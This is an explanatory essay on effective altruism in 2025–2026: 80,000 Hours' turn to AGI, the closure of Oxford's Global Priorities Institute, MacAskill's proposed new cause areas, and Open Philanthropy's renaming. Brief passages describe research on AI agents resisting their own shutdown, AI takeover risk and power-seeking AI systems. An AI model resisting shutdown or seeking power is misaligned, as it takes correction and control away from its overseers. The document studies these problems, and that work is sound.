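# Effective altruism in 2025: the turn to AGI and the renaming of Open Philanthropy

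## 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible, and the movement built around it since about 2009. Its members put unusual weight on choosing which problems to work on. Most of their money and work goes to a handful of broad problems, which they call cause areas: global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and global catastrophic risks, meaning worldwide disasters such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The case for working on catastrophic risks often relies on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

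EA researchers compare cause areas by importance, tractability and neglectedness, a test that 80,000 Hours (2026), the movement's main careers organisation, still lists among its key tools. The test can be written as the product of three ratios: the good done per percent of the problem solved, the percent solved per percent increase in resources, and the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness, the last ratio, strongly affects the result, because a million dollars adds 10% to the resources of a field that spends ten million a year but only 0.01% to those of a field that spends ten billion.

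A few organisations are central to the movement. GiveWell looks for cost-effective health charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, supports student groups and hosts the EA Forum, the main discussion site. 80,000 Hours, which William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011 and named after the hours in a typical career, advises people on their work. Much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gives on the advice of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). According to GiveWell's August entry in the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment for GiveWell grants to $1 billion.

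EA briefly had another very large donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job in order to donate. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. EA lost his funding and its reputation suffered. 80,000 Hours also lost its chief executive, Howie Lempel, who left to run its parent charity through the aftermath. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that the interim arrangements, which lasted until Niel Bowerman took the job in January 2024, had made long-term planning hard.

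### The argument of March 2025

Bowerman's long-term plan came fourteen months later, on 20 March 2025, when Bowerman and 80,000 Hours published *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the EA Forum. They announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They described 80,000 Hours as cause-impartial, meaning willing to work on whichever cause does the most good, and said that impartiality now required the narrower focus. They argued that AGI may come by 2030, that the time to influence it is short, and that 80,000 Hours can move people into the work.

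Staff claimed only that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", and that this was much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. They cited the aggregate forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of what might limit the growth of AI systems, and the views of insiders at AI companies. David Mathers, a commenter in the Forum thread, objected that an AI could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing a couple of benchmarks, assembling a model car and imitating a person, without ever doing a task that takes days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a "mediocre proxy", included mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. He said that staff internally used a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, under which AGI is a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks,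 including learning new skills. The definition matters because people who disagree about AGI dates often have different systems in mind.

The argument requires only that AGI by 2030 be plausible, not that it be likely. Someone who gives it a one-in-five chance can still accept the conclusion if the stakes are high enough and extra people make a real difference. The argument therefore depends heavily on its other premises.

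80,000 Hours argued that early effort would have more influence than later effort because laws and norms around AI were not yet settled. Its strategy statement of May 2026 also describes the problem as neglected, estimating that a few thousand people work on it, compared with millions on conventional social issues. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who was more alarmed, challenged this premise. He saw no credible path to solving alignment and enforcing global treaties in the time available, and thought that talk of helping the transition "go well" gave false comfort. He also thought the organisation's earlier advice to join AI companies and improve them from within had helped the companies but failed to improve safety. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, replied that staff were less pessimistic than Miller about the outcome but more pessimistic about halting development, and that working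 out how a pause might function would be within scope. Both sides considered the problem urgent but disagreed about what a recruit could usefully do, a question the announcement left open and on which it aimed to develop "deeper views" in 2025.

80,000 Hours had better evidence that it can influence people, at least within EA. It reported that in the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named it as important for getting involved in the movement, more than named any other factor, and 34% put it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. But it may recruit well for EA because it covers many causes, and the survey doesn't measure whether it would recruit as well with a narrower focus.

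Commenters in the thread also debated whether the shift assumes longtermism. zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, argued that ranking existential risk above all other causes does require it, possibly in a "fanatical" form that lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate every decision. He or she thought a central EA organisation should give some weight to causes that don't depend on longtermism. Robi Rahman answered that the prospect of everyone dying soon is reason enough to put existential risk first. Michael Dickens said that caring about extinction doesn't require longtermism, but that ranking it above factory farming or the best health charities probably does. Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough that the argument didn't need fanaticism, but granted that it may require some concern for future beings. The 2026 statement is clearer on this point, listing improving the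 prospects of future generations among the organisation's founding assumptions.

### What changed and what stayed

The change affected new articles most. Staff said they would stop writing about topics unrelated to making AGI go well, do little or no research into careers in other fields, and do less to build the EA community. They would judge new articles by how much each would help AI go better, so other topics could still qualify, such as biosecurity where AI raises the danger.

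On the podcast, co-host Luisa Rodriguez counted about 12 AI episodes among the 38 that the team released on its main feed in 2024. Bowerman estimated the share at about 40% over the previous two years. By either count, the new target of about 80% meant at least doubling that share. Rodriguez said she was sorry to do less on invertebrate welfare and global health.

Elsewhere the changes were smaller. In a comment on 4 April, Bowerman wrote that the job board would raise its bar somewhat for roles outside AI safety. It would automate more of its listings in global health, climate change and animal welfare, relying on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, so that staff could spend their time on AI roles. Advisers would still speak to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants mainly interested in areas outside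 AI. The headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, already focused on AI. The old articles stayed online with less promotion, and new visitors would still land first on the career guide, which teaches a way of choosing a career rather than giving a single answer.

The pattern reflects how much time each task takes away from work on AI. Listing one more job in malaria prevention takes a few minutes, but researching an article on nuclear security occupies a writer for weeks.

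80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, wrote that there was no separate non-AI part to spin off, because the new approach continued a direction of many years. Some critics partly agreed. Noah Birnbaum, who helps run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said that organisers there were already uneasy about sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for general advice, because they knew how heavily it leaned towards AI. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought that advocating openly was a substantial improvement on only appearing to be open. The rankings stayed almost unchanged, but 80,000 Hours greatly changed how it allocated writers and podcast hours and how it described itself to the public. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version for its own website, includes a section in which the organisation denies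 any change in values.

### Objections on the Forum

In the most popular comment, a user called Rockwell lamented the change. Rockwell found the new direction convincing, even exciting, but still thought the old organisation ought to exist. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years refining a careers service for many causes and building trust and a search-engine ranking, Rockwell argued, and smaller projects could not replace it in the short term. Birnbaum said that participants in the Chicago group's introductory course used to finish by signing up for a call with 80,000 Hours, and that the organisers would now probably have to send them elsewhere. Zdgroff cited a survey in which about 30% of people who identify with EA said they would not have joined had it not focused on their own top cause.

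Staff mostly conceded the loss but disputed how much it mattered. Koehler hoped that urgency would attract new audiences, such as older people whom the earlier messages had not interested, but accepted that the total might shrink. Chana Messinger, then new to the staff, called the narrowing of EA's entry route "definitely a hit" but worth it overall. Bowerman said more bluntly that the purpose of 80,000 Hours is to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Nick Laing, who had complained about the announcement's upbeat tone, replied that it still plays an enormous role in bringing them in. Laing has a point, because an organisation that stops filling a role can leave a gap even if filling that role was not its goal.

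It was unclear whether anyone else would fill the gap. Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, wanted general career resources to exist but said CEA lacked the staff to build them. Robinson and others in the thread looked to Probably Good, a smaller careers organisation that had just announced it was restarting its advising, and to Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare. A commenter called Jason made the best case for not worrying, arguing that career advice, unlike the Forum or a university group, is not a natural monopoly, so nothing prevents a service for other causes if advisers, users and funders want one. Jason would still have liked more notice.

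If both services should exist, the AI one could launch under a new name, as Håkon Harnes and Rockwell each requested. Jakob Lohmar argued that EA should have one careers organisation that covers all causes, and that it should be 80,000 Hours because it is the best candidate. Jason replied that EA also needs a strong careers organisation for AI risk, quickly, and that 80,000 Hours is the best candidate for that too. The choice then depends on which gap would be worse to leave open for the next one to three years, and which gap others could fill more easily. Because the answer depends heavily on AGI timelines, people with different timelines will keep disagreeing.

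Koehler said that staff had considered a second website, possibly called "10,000 Hours", but leaned weakly towards changing the existing one. A new site would need time to find readers. Koehler was more concerned that the existing site claimed to tell people what they needed to know for a high-impact career while saying too little about short timelines. Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, offered a counterexample. Barbe found EA by searching for ways to do good at work and would have skipped a site about AI, but later gave more to AI than to anything else. This is only one story, but it suggests how a narrower brand could lose AI safety some recruits. David Reinstein worried instead that if 80,000 Hours kept its general brand, people might assume that somebody was still handling careers in global health. Staff sided with Barbe on branding and planned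 to keep the "impactful careers" label while putting AI up front.

The remaining worry was that 80,000 Hours might be wrong about timelines. Harnes argued that if AI progress levels off, the focus on AGI could damage the organisation's credibility for years. Koehler accepted this, and added that slow progress would be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world. Siebe Rozendal asked why nobody counts the reputation it would gain from being right. These answers don't address the effect on other fields. A user called Maxtandy argued that several years with few new entrants leave a field stagnant and short of ideas, and that nobody can restore those years afterwards. Rockwell argued that if AGI is five years off, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity specialists at their best now, whatever they believe about AI. Fenwick largely agreed, and counted work on nuclear and biological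 risk as in scope where it bears on a world with advanced AI. That exception doesn't extend to global health and animal welfare. Fenwick said that work remained incredibly valuable, and that 80,000 Hours was only deciding where its own next efforts would do most good.

### Results

80,000 Hours published its review in September 2025 and warned that its brevity made it more positive than a fuller review would have been. Some of the most striking numbers come from programmes that staff had begun before the organisation announced its strategy. They restarted headhunting in 2023 and decided on a video programme in mid-2024. The strategy gave both programmes a clearer purpose.

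| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement hours with content | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 | Over twice the 2024 total by September 2025 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 | About 1,400 expected for 2025 |
| Headhunting searches | none | 98 | 129 | 100 in April to June 2025 |
| Staff | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 50 in early 2026 |

(The staff figures up to 2024 are full-time equivalents and include contractors. The later one counts "primary staff", so the growth is real but the exact rate is uncertain.)

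Video accounts for most of the jump in engagement. The new channel, AI in Context, opened in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The film drew nearly two million views in its first week and had 5.1 million by the time of the review. A second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", passed three million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025. These are big audiences for the subject, but view counts don't measure how many viewers go on to change careers. Staff also suspected that people who watch the podcast on YouTube may be less engaged than those who listen elsewhere.

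Advising changed little, though advisers raised their bar for applications, which cut calls by about a fifth, and began approaching promising people directly. Their target for the first quarter of 2026 was roughly 300 calls.

Headhunting is closer to the outcome that 80,000 Hours cares about, which is people getting jobs. Between 2023 and the review, staff ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. Subtracting the totals for 2023 and 2024 leaves 264 searches in 2025, more than in the two earlier years combined. The increase came from using a language model to draw up the lists. Searches that had taken staff between two and five hours now took them as little as five minutes. By early 2026 staff were shifting their development effort from fully automated searches to searches that a person runs with AI help, because they thought a few excellent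 lists for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. In August 2026 De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter and placed more than 40 people since 2025. De Santis said the main constraint was that roughly half of the people whom employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in the database.

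The job board has the larger placement totals. Staff knew of 142 people who found positions through it in 2024, and a later survey of 91 organisations found around 181 new placements. Employers in that survey reported more weak applicants from the board than before, but their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10.

Cost is harder to judge. In a comment on the Forum copy of 80,000 Hours' review, Vasco Grilo divided total spending by engagement hours and got $14.9 an hour for 2022 and $18.0 for 2024. Both years precede the announcement, so the rise isn't evidence for or against it. The ratio also counts spending on advising and headhunting as if it were spending on content. A fair test would compare the cost of each extra person in useful AI work before and after March 2025, and weigh the result against the people other fields failed to gain. 80,000 Hours has published no such comparison.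 Outsiders will also have less information in future, since short updates every six months have replaced the long reviews, according to 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*.

### The timeline premise in 2026

The announcement rested on a forecast. In October 2026, Todd checked eighteen months of predictions against events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote its March 2025 article on AGI by 2030. That article argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. So far they have. The article's numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 erred on the slow side. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical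 events, underestimated progress most, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

"Almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and fairly close on two other tests. The large miss was in the direction Todd describes. Forecasters expected models to score 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and the actual score was 82%.

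In the Forum thread, Maxtandy had cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, as a source for longer timelines. Fenwick replied by quoting the tournament's dates, which Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind it, had given on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Asked when an advanced AI system with a long list of capabilities would exist, domain experts said 2046 and superforecasters 2060.

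Those dates are sixteen and thirty years later than the 2030 in 80,000 Hours' premise, but part of the gap comes from the age of the forecasts. On Metaculus, where Fenwick understood the definition of AGI to be the same, the forecast moved from around 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 by the time of the announcement. A median also gives little information about the chance of a much earlier arrival, which is what "plausible by 2030" concerns. If superforecasters have recently been the slowest group to see progress coming, their late dates deserve some discount, though how much is unclear because a benchmark score is a much narrower thing to predict than the arrival of AGI. On balance, the premise looks stronger than it did in March 2025.

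80,000 Hours reaffirmed the strategy in its statement of May 2026, which describes its focus as "existential-scale issues" from advanced AI. The statement names AI systems that seek power for themselves, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks, and calls these the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It gives a later date than before, saying that AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will exist "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. A footnote explains that the date is deliberately conservative, to keep the page from going out of date, and does not give the authors' current view. The organisation was also expanding because of the strategy. Koehler's *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, also from May 2026, advertised eight open positions and called staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

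80,000 Hours has not said in advance what would change its mind. In its announcement, it promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong. One user in the Forum thread asked whether it would publish them. Another, untanglerfish, proposed that it commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Neither got an answer in the thread. The 2026 statement says only that priorities would change if staff no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, and sets no threshold.

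## The Global Priorities Institute closes and MacAskill proposes a new agenda

80,000 Hours reached its decision through cause prioritisation, EA researchers' term for comparing cause areas. In the same year, EA lost its main academic centre for this research and two research teams at its largest funder.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied questions about how to do the most good from an impartial standpoint. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited the founding director, Hilary Greaves, with building an academic community around these questions. GPI held 20 workshops, ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers, and trained young economists who went on to Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

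Its researchers often disagreed with one another. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argued that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. David Thorstad replied to arguments of this type in *High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds only f × v, whatever r is. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century, because the risk returns in the next. To expect an astronomical payoff, a longtermist must also believe that the risk will later fall and stay low.

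GPI also did a lot of work on AI. Elliott Thornley studied how to build a capable AI agent that doesn't interfere with its own off switch. Thornley proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, and proposed training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later. Charles Jones, an economist affiliated with GPI, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth from AI.

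The institute's closing page gives no reason for the closure, and nobody appears to have published one elsewhere. The EA Forum wiki entry *Global Priorities Institute* lists a £2 million seed grant to the institute from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million pledged by two private philanthropists. Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,065,000 in February 2023 and later announced two more grants totalling £2,395,000.

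Vivalt, who resigned for personal reasons before the institute closed, wrote in reply to a question on the EA Forum that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously", which suggested some different decisions at the margin. But Vivalt said outsiders had overstated the institute's dependence on Open Philanthropy, which was only one of its funders and whose grants could cover many years. Vivalt also said that GPI had cut back its fellowship for PhD students mainly because it took so much of researchers' time. These remarks don't explain the closure, since an institute with less money can continue at a smaller size.

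Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had closed a year earlier. According to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down*, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Nothing public links GPI's closure to that dispute.

### Two research teams disband

Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks (GCR) ended in mid-2025 without a public announcement. The person who had led it in its last year told a Forum user that it "never really achieved product-market fit". The grantmaking teams already had wide remits and knew their fields and the people in them better than a central team could. The former lead thought a separate team works better in global health because researchers there can study an unfamiliar literature and build a quantitative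 model. The GCR team had mostly helped other teams with assorted projects and worked on better ways to evaluate grants. Leaders doubted that it would answer their biggest strategic questions and thought its staff could do more good elsewhere.

A second team, Worldview Investigations, had studied the large uncertainties behind the funder's strategy. It wound down later in the year because its members left for other jobs. The former lead acknowledged that the GCR side no longer had much capacity for pure research, but said grantmaking there is close to research in practice.

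So some prioritisation has moved into the grantmaking teams, and closing the central team may have done little harm if it wasn't really comparing causes. But a team that can judge which biosecurity project to fund is much less likely to conclude that biosecurity deserves only half its current budget, or that the money should go to a problem nobody works on yet. GPI and Worldview Investigations were freer to consider such changes, and EA probably has less capacity to do so than it did in 2024.

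Forethought, a research nonprofit where MacAskill is now a senior research fellow, fills part of the gap left by GPI. It is separate from the similarly named Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill founded in 2018. The foundation worked closely with GPI and closed in 2024, according to its entry on the Forum wiki.

### MacAskill's third way

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that very few people were still trying to work out which new problems EA should take on. He drafted the essay for that year's Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run EA organisations, and posted it on the EA Forum on 10 October.

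MacAskill rejects two attitudes he has encountered toward EA. Some people, many of them working on AI safety, see it as a legacy movement that found the most important problem early and can now fade away. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposes a "third way", in which EA continues its older work but also takes on helping the transition to a society with AGI go well as one of its main missions. He calls the wider field AGI preparedness, and it covers the full range of problems that AGI may bring, not only AI takeover.

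MacAskill counts five cause areas on EA's current menu: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work such as building the movement. His illustrative new menu keeps all five and adds eleven more.

| Added cause area | What people would work on |
|---|---|
| AI character | How AI systems should behave, and how far they should simply obey |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests, and how to treat them if they do |
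| Rights of AIs | What economic and political rights AIs should have |
| Persuasion and epistemic disruption | AI that manipulates people or makes the truth harder to find |
| AI for better reasoning | Tools that help people decide and coordinate |
| AI-enabled coups | Small groups of people using AI to seize power |
| Democracy preservation | Keeping democratic institutions working |
| Gradual disempowerment | People slowly losing influence as AI takes over more of their roles |
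| Space governance | Who may claim and use resources beyond Earth |
| S-risks | Futures that contain suffering on a vast scale |
| Macrostrategy | The overall picture, including which problems matter most |

MacAskill also suggests that perhaps 30% or more of EA's teaching material should cover causes outside global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biological risks, and that about half of its online debate should concern the transition to a post-AGI society. He suggests that about 15% of people work mainly on the new causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half keep in mind the possibility of moving to them in a few years. He counts AI safety among the classic causes, so the 15% would not include people already working on it.

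MacAskill gives two main reasons for this agenda. The first is that the new areas, taken together, matter at least as much as technical alignment and biological risks but get far less attention. Training programmes steadily bring recruits into AI safety, and a technical researcher at some AI companies could start on around $1 million a year including equity. Someone worried about coups has almost no comparable route. The second reason is that EA's habits suit these areas unusually well, because AI may change the world quickly and people will have to keep changing their minds.

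His second reason is that EA has become "intellectually adrift". He finds the Forum underwhelming and thinks many of EA's best thinkers have stopped debating it in public, which gives others less reason to join in. He thinks the new causes might reverse the decline because they are full of open questions.

Others had given MacAskill a third argument, that people with an EA outlook do unusually valuable work even within AI safety. He supports it with a list of prominent safety researchers that Caleb Parikh had posted under an earlier essay by Koehler. Parikh's comment opened with a warning that MacAskill doesn't quote: "There's definitely some selection bias (I know a lot of EAs)". A Forum user called titotal objected that the people who shape AGI most are those building it at the leading companies, and would not say that almost all of them hold EA values. The list shows that EA has produced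 or attracted many leading safety researchers, but it is weak evidence that the next recruit from EA will do better than one from elsewhere.

*Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025) gives a fuller version of this argument. Koehler argues that nobody has a reliable plan for AGI, so the people working on it must be able to change course on their own. They will also face new moral questions in a field full of money and hype, and an explicitly moral community can help them resist both. Koehler thinks the AI safety community is less suited to this because it wants to look professional and avoids big moral questions. Holly Elmore replied that EA's work on AI safety had become a "talent program for Anthropic", with an agenda not open to renegotiation. Ben West answered that in his experience EAs do a disproportionate share of the scrappy, unglamorous safety work.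 Elmore didn't dispute this directly, but said that jobs at the leading companies still attract the most talented people.

### Principles and public relations

"Principles-first EA" means promoting EA's way of reasoning rather than a fixed list of causes. Tobias Häberli's *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, from January 2025, had already described how efforts to preserve this approach often turned into discussions of "AI Safety vs. everything else". MacAskill supports the idea but worries that people use it as an excuse to keep the old causes. He argues that if EA follows principles, its priorities should change when the world does, and may even converge on one area for a time. He compares EA to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back a company in any industry but has recently given most of its places to AI companies.

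David Reinstein asked for a prominent example of the principle being used as cover. In his essay, MacAskill cites only a general impression from conversations and online discussion, so the charge is hard to assess. Zdgroff argued that a wide range of causes shows newcomers how flexible the principles are, and said he would worry if AI took up more than 50–60% of the discussion. MacAskill's target for online debate is at the bottom of that range.

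MacAskill is harsher about what he calls a "PR mentality". After FTX collapsed, he says, leading EAs began to ask whether a statement would help the brand, when they should have asked whether it was true and important. He thinks this did little for EA's reputation and weakened its public debate. He also thinks EA will be controversial whatever it does, so a little more controversy would do less harm than people fear. David Moss distinguished suppressing an idea, which he agreed was corrosive, from testing how an audience understands it. For instance, some listeners take "AI safety" to mean stopping all AI development. MacAskill accepted the distinction.

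The claim that EA is adrift met more resistance. In the most upvoted reply, Nick Laing listed recent successes, such as a record $310 million that GiveWell had raised from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and argued that a movement can do great good between bursts of new ideas. MacAskill answered that the question for EA is whether people are doing the most good, and that a large mistake in priorities could mean losing much of the possible impact. An academic called lilly thought that much of the discussion had moved to magazines and journals, which have editors and wider audiences. A user called cb distrusted the whole argument because it starts from what would be good for EA rather than for the world. That seems logically right to me, though a livelier EA could still be useful if the case for the new causes holds up independently.

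### Too few places to work

MacAskill's main caution is that the new areas can't yet absorb many people. They lack the organisations and fellowships that make AI safety easy to enter. He expects that at first a few people will build these while most pursue other careers and wait, as he says happened with AI takeover and biological risks around 2014.

Cb went further, arguing that in a young field with few mentors and little feedback, a newcomer can easily achieve nothing or push the field in a bad direction. Cb added that the few people with the judgement to do well would also be valuable in AI safety. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, would not double the number of people working in these areas if most of the new people thought in consequentialist terms. Raymond worried that they might miss problems of culture and institutions that don't reduce to effects on individuals.

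Money seems to be less of a constraint. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. This suggests that the new causes first need founders and researchers who can define a project. Jakob Lohmar added that with ten or twenty candidate causes, finding out which are promising becomes more valuable. But MacAskill proposed tripling the number of causes in the same year that EA lost much of its capacity to compare them.

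He does want EA to get better at using people and money, and he sketches a simple model of this in a footnote:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good that EA does, K its money, L its labour and A its culture and knowledge. If money and labour both double, a 10% improvement in A is worth twice as much as before. MacAskill expects a lot of new money and growing numbers of people, so he would now put more effort into A. He notes that the model overstates this gain because returns diminish as EA grows, but improving A still becomes more valuable.

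### Short timelines

If AGI arrives in three years, a new field has little time to produce anything. MacAskill accepts that work on the new causes would be less valuable in that case, but thinks it would still have some value and that slower scenarios matter too. He doubts that people would have the most influence if AGI came very soon, because events would be chaotic and decision-makers would know less.

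MacAskill's best argument is about students. A typical member of a university EA group is about 20, and almost all need three years before they can contribute much to AI safety. They would start in 2028 at best, which is too late to help with alignment if AGI comes very soon, but problems such as AI rights will still need people after that. The argument is persuasive for students but has little bearing on experienced people, who could switch to alignment now. MacAskill also takes seriously the counterargument that AI safety is growing fast and student groups should take advantage of that. He would like campuses to have both kinds of group, with shared events. The faster progress of the past year strengthens his point about students, but it also weakens the case for asking anyone else to spend years building a new field.

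### If takeover is likely

MacAskill concedes that his two main reasons may look weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher and an early figure in EA, thought MacAskill had conceded too much. If there is a 90% chance of takeover, and a 90% chance that humanity wastes the future even if it avoids one, the chance of a near-best future is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Eliminating either risk raises that chance to 10%, but halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

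MacAskill replied with a less convenient case, in which the chance of takeover is 90% and other problems would destroy half of the remaining value. The future is then worth 5% of its potential. Eliminating takeover risk raises that to 50%, and halving both problems raises it to 41%. He still favoured working on both, since halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

The same numbers also partly support the sceptic. Halving only the takeover risk raises the value from 5% to 27.5%, while halving only the other losses raises it to 7.5%. Someone with these beliefs should therefore put most effort into reducing takeover risk, unless the other problems are much easier to reduce. But the case for the new causes gets stronger as AI safety work succeeds, because once takeover risk has been halved, halving the other losses adds nearly 14 percentage points instead of 2.5.

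RobertM, who works at Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed more fundamentally. He expects humans to lose control of events to superintelligence whether or not it is friendly. On that view, preserving democracy matters mainly as a way to get a friendly one. Parikh disagreed, and thought work on coups and persuasion was probably more useful at the margin than extra alignment research. They differ about how much people will still decide after superintelligence arrives, which an estimate of takeover risk would not settle.

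Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that some of the new problems can be solved without pausing AI development for decades. For example, understanding AI welfare may require a theory of consciousness. Dai feared that a movement built around these causes would become attached to its answers and make a pause harder to secure. MacAskill favours a pause at roughly human-level AI, but thinks the early months of any delay are the most valuable. On his assumptions, extending a delay from six months to a year gains at least as much as extending it from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve.

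Dai answered that this changes if several problems all need solving. If one problem has a 50% chance of being solved with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, the first decade helps more than the second. If four such independent problems must all be solved, the chances are about 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade helps slightly more. How much a short pause achieves therefore depends on whether partial success is worth having, which MacAskill's approach assumes and Dai's example does not. Preparing for a pause is not on MacAskill's list, and in April 2026 Michael Dickens asked why it was not a top priority, given that MacAskill supports a pause.

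### MacAskill's work in 2026

MacAskill has since worked mostly on the causes themselves. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists two articles from January 2026 that take up objections to the essay: *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, with Mia Taylor, and *Beyond Existential Risk*, with Guive Assadi. That month he also published a series on an international project to build AGI, with a proposed global convention to govern very rapid AI progress. That comes closer to what Dickens wanted than anything in the essay. *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, written with Fin Moorhouse and published in March, is aimed at the shortage of things for newcomers to do.

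MacAskill has said most about AI character. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared shaping it to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers to heads of state. A few people at a handful of companies currently decide what character AI systems have. He would like these systems to have a broad, uncontroversial concern for others, so that an AI asked about a moral dilemma might help the person reflect without promoting a particular moral theory.

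The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that an AI with no goals beyond following instructions might be the safest kind, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this "a great argument" and said the question was empirical. But he suspected that an AI trained on text by people with goals would acquire some goal anyway, and that a benign one would be better than whatever it would otherwise acquire. He also suggested making AI systems risk-averse, so that even a misaligned one would prefer a safe bargain with people to a gamble on taking over. In June he published *Risk-Averse AIs* with Thornley, who had worked on the shutdown problem at GPI. If the idea works, it would reduce takeover risk too, which would make the choice between AI safety and at least this new cause less stark than the arithmetic suggests.

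## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Most of the causes on MacAskill's list have few organisations working on them and would need a patient funder. The obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and set out to bring in other wealthy donors.

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any way of doing good, and worked on it with Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became independent on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the two groups would not have chosen to merge if they had met that year. GiveWell had a reputation for thorough and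 fairly uncontroversial advice, while Open Philanthropy wanted to make bets that many people would dispute. It became a limited liability company, giving up a tax deduction on its running costs so that it could also recommend investments and political donations.

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so Coefficient Giving's staff find and recommend its grants. Tuna chairs both organisations. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said the couple had always meant the research to serve other donors too. In the early years, though, staff focused mostly on being able to give away the couple's own fortune fast enough.

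### Reasons for the new name

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, made the case for more donors in an essay that Coefficient Giving (2025) published on 18 November. He wrote that three in four of the richest billionaires in the United States had given less than 5% of their fortunes, and that donors often told staff they held back because they weren't confident of finding outstanding places to give. Since 2014 his organisation had directed over $4 billion, most of it from Good Ventures. Other donors had contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

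The old name had been causing confusion. Naina Bajekal, who runs communications, explained in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. Some journalists assumed Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it came from the Open Society Foundations.

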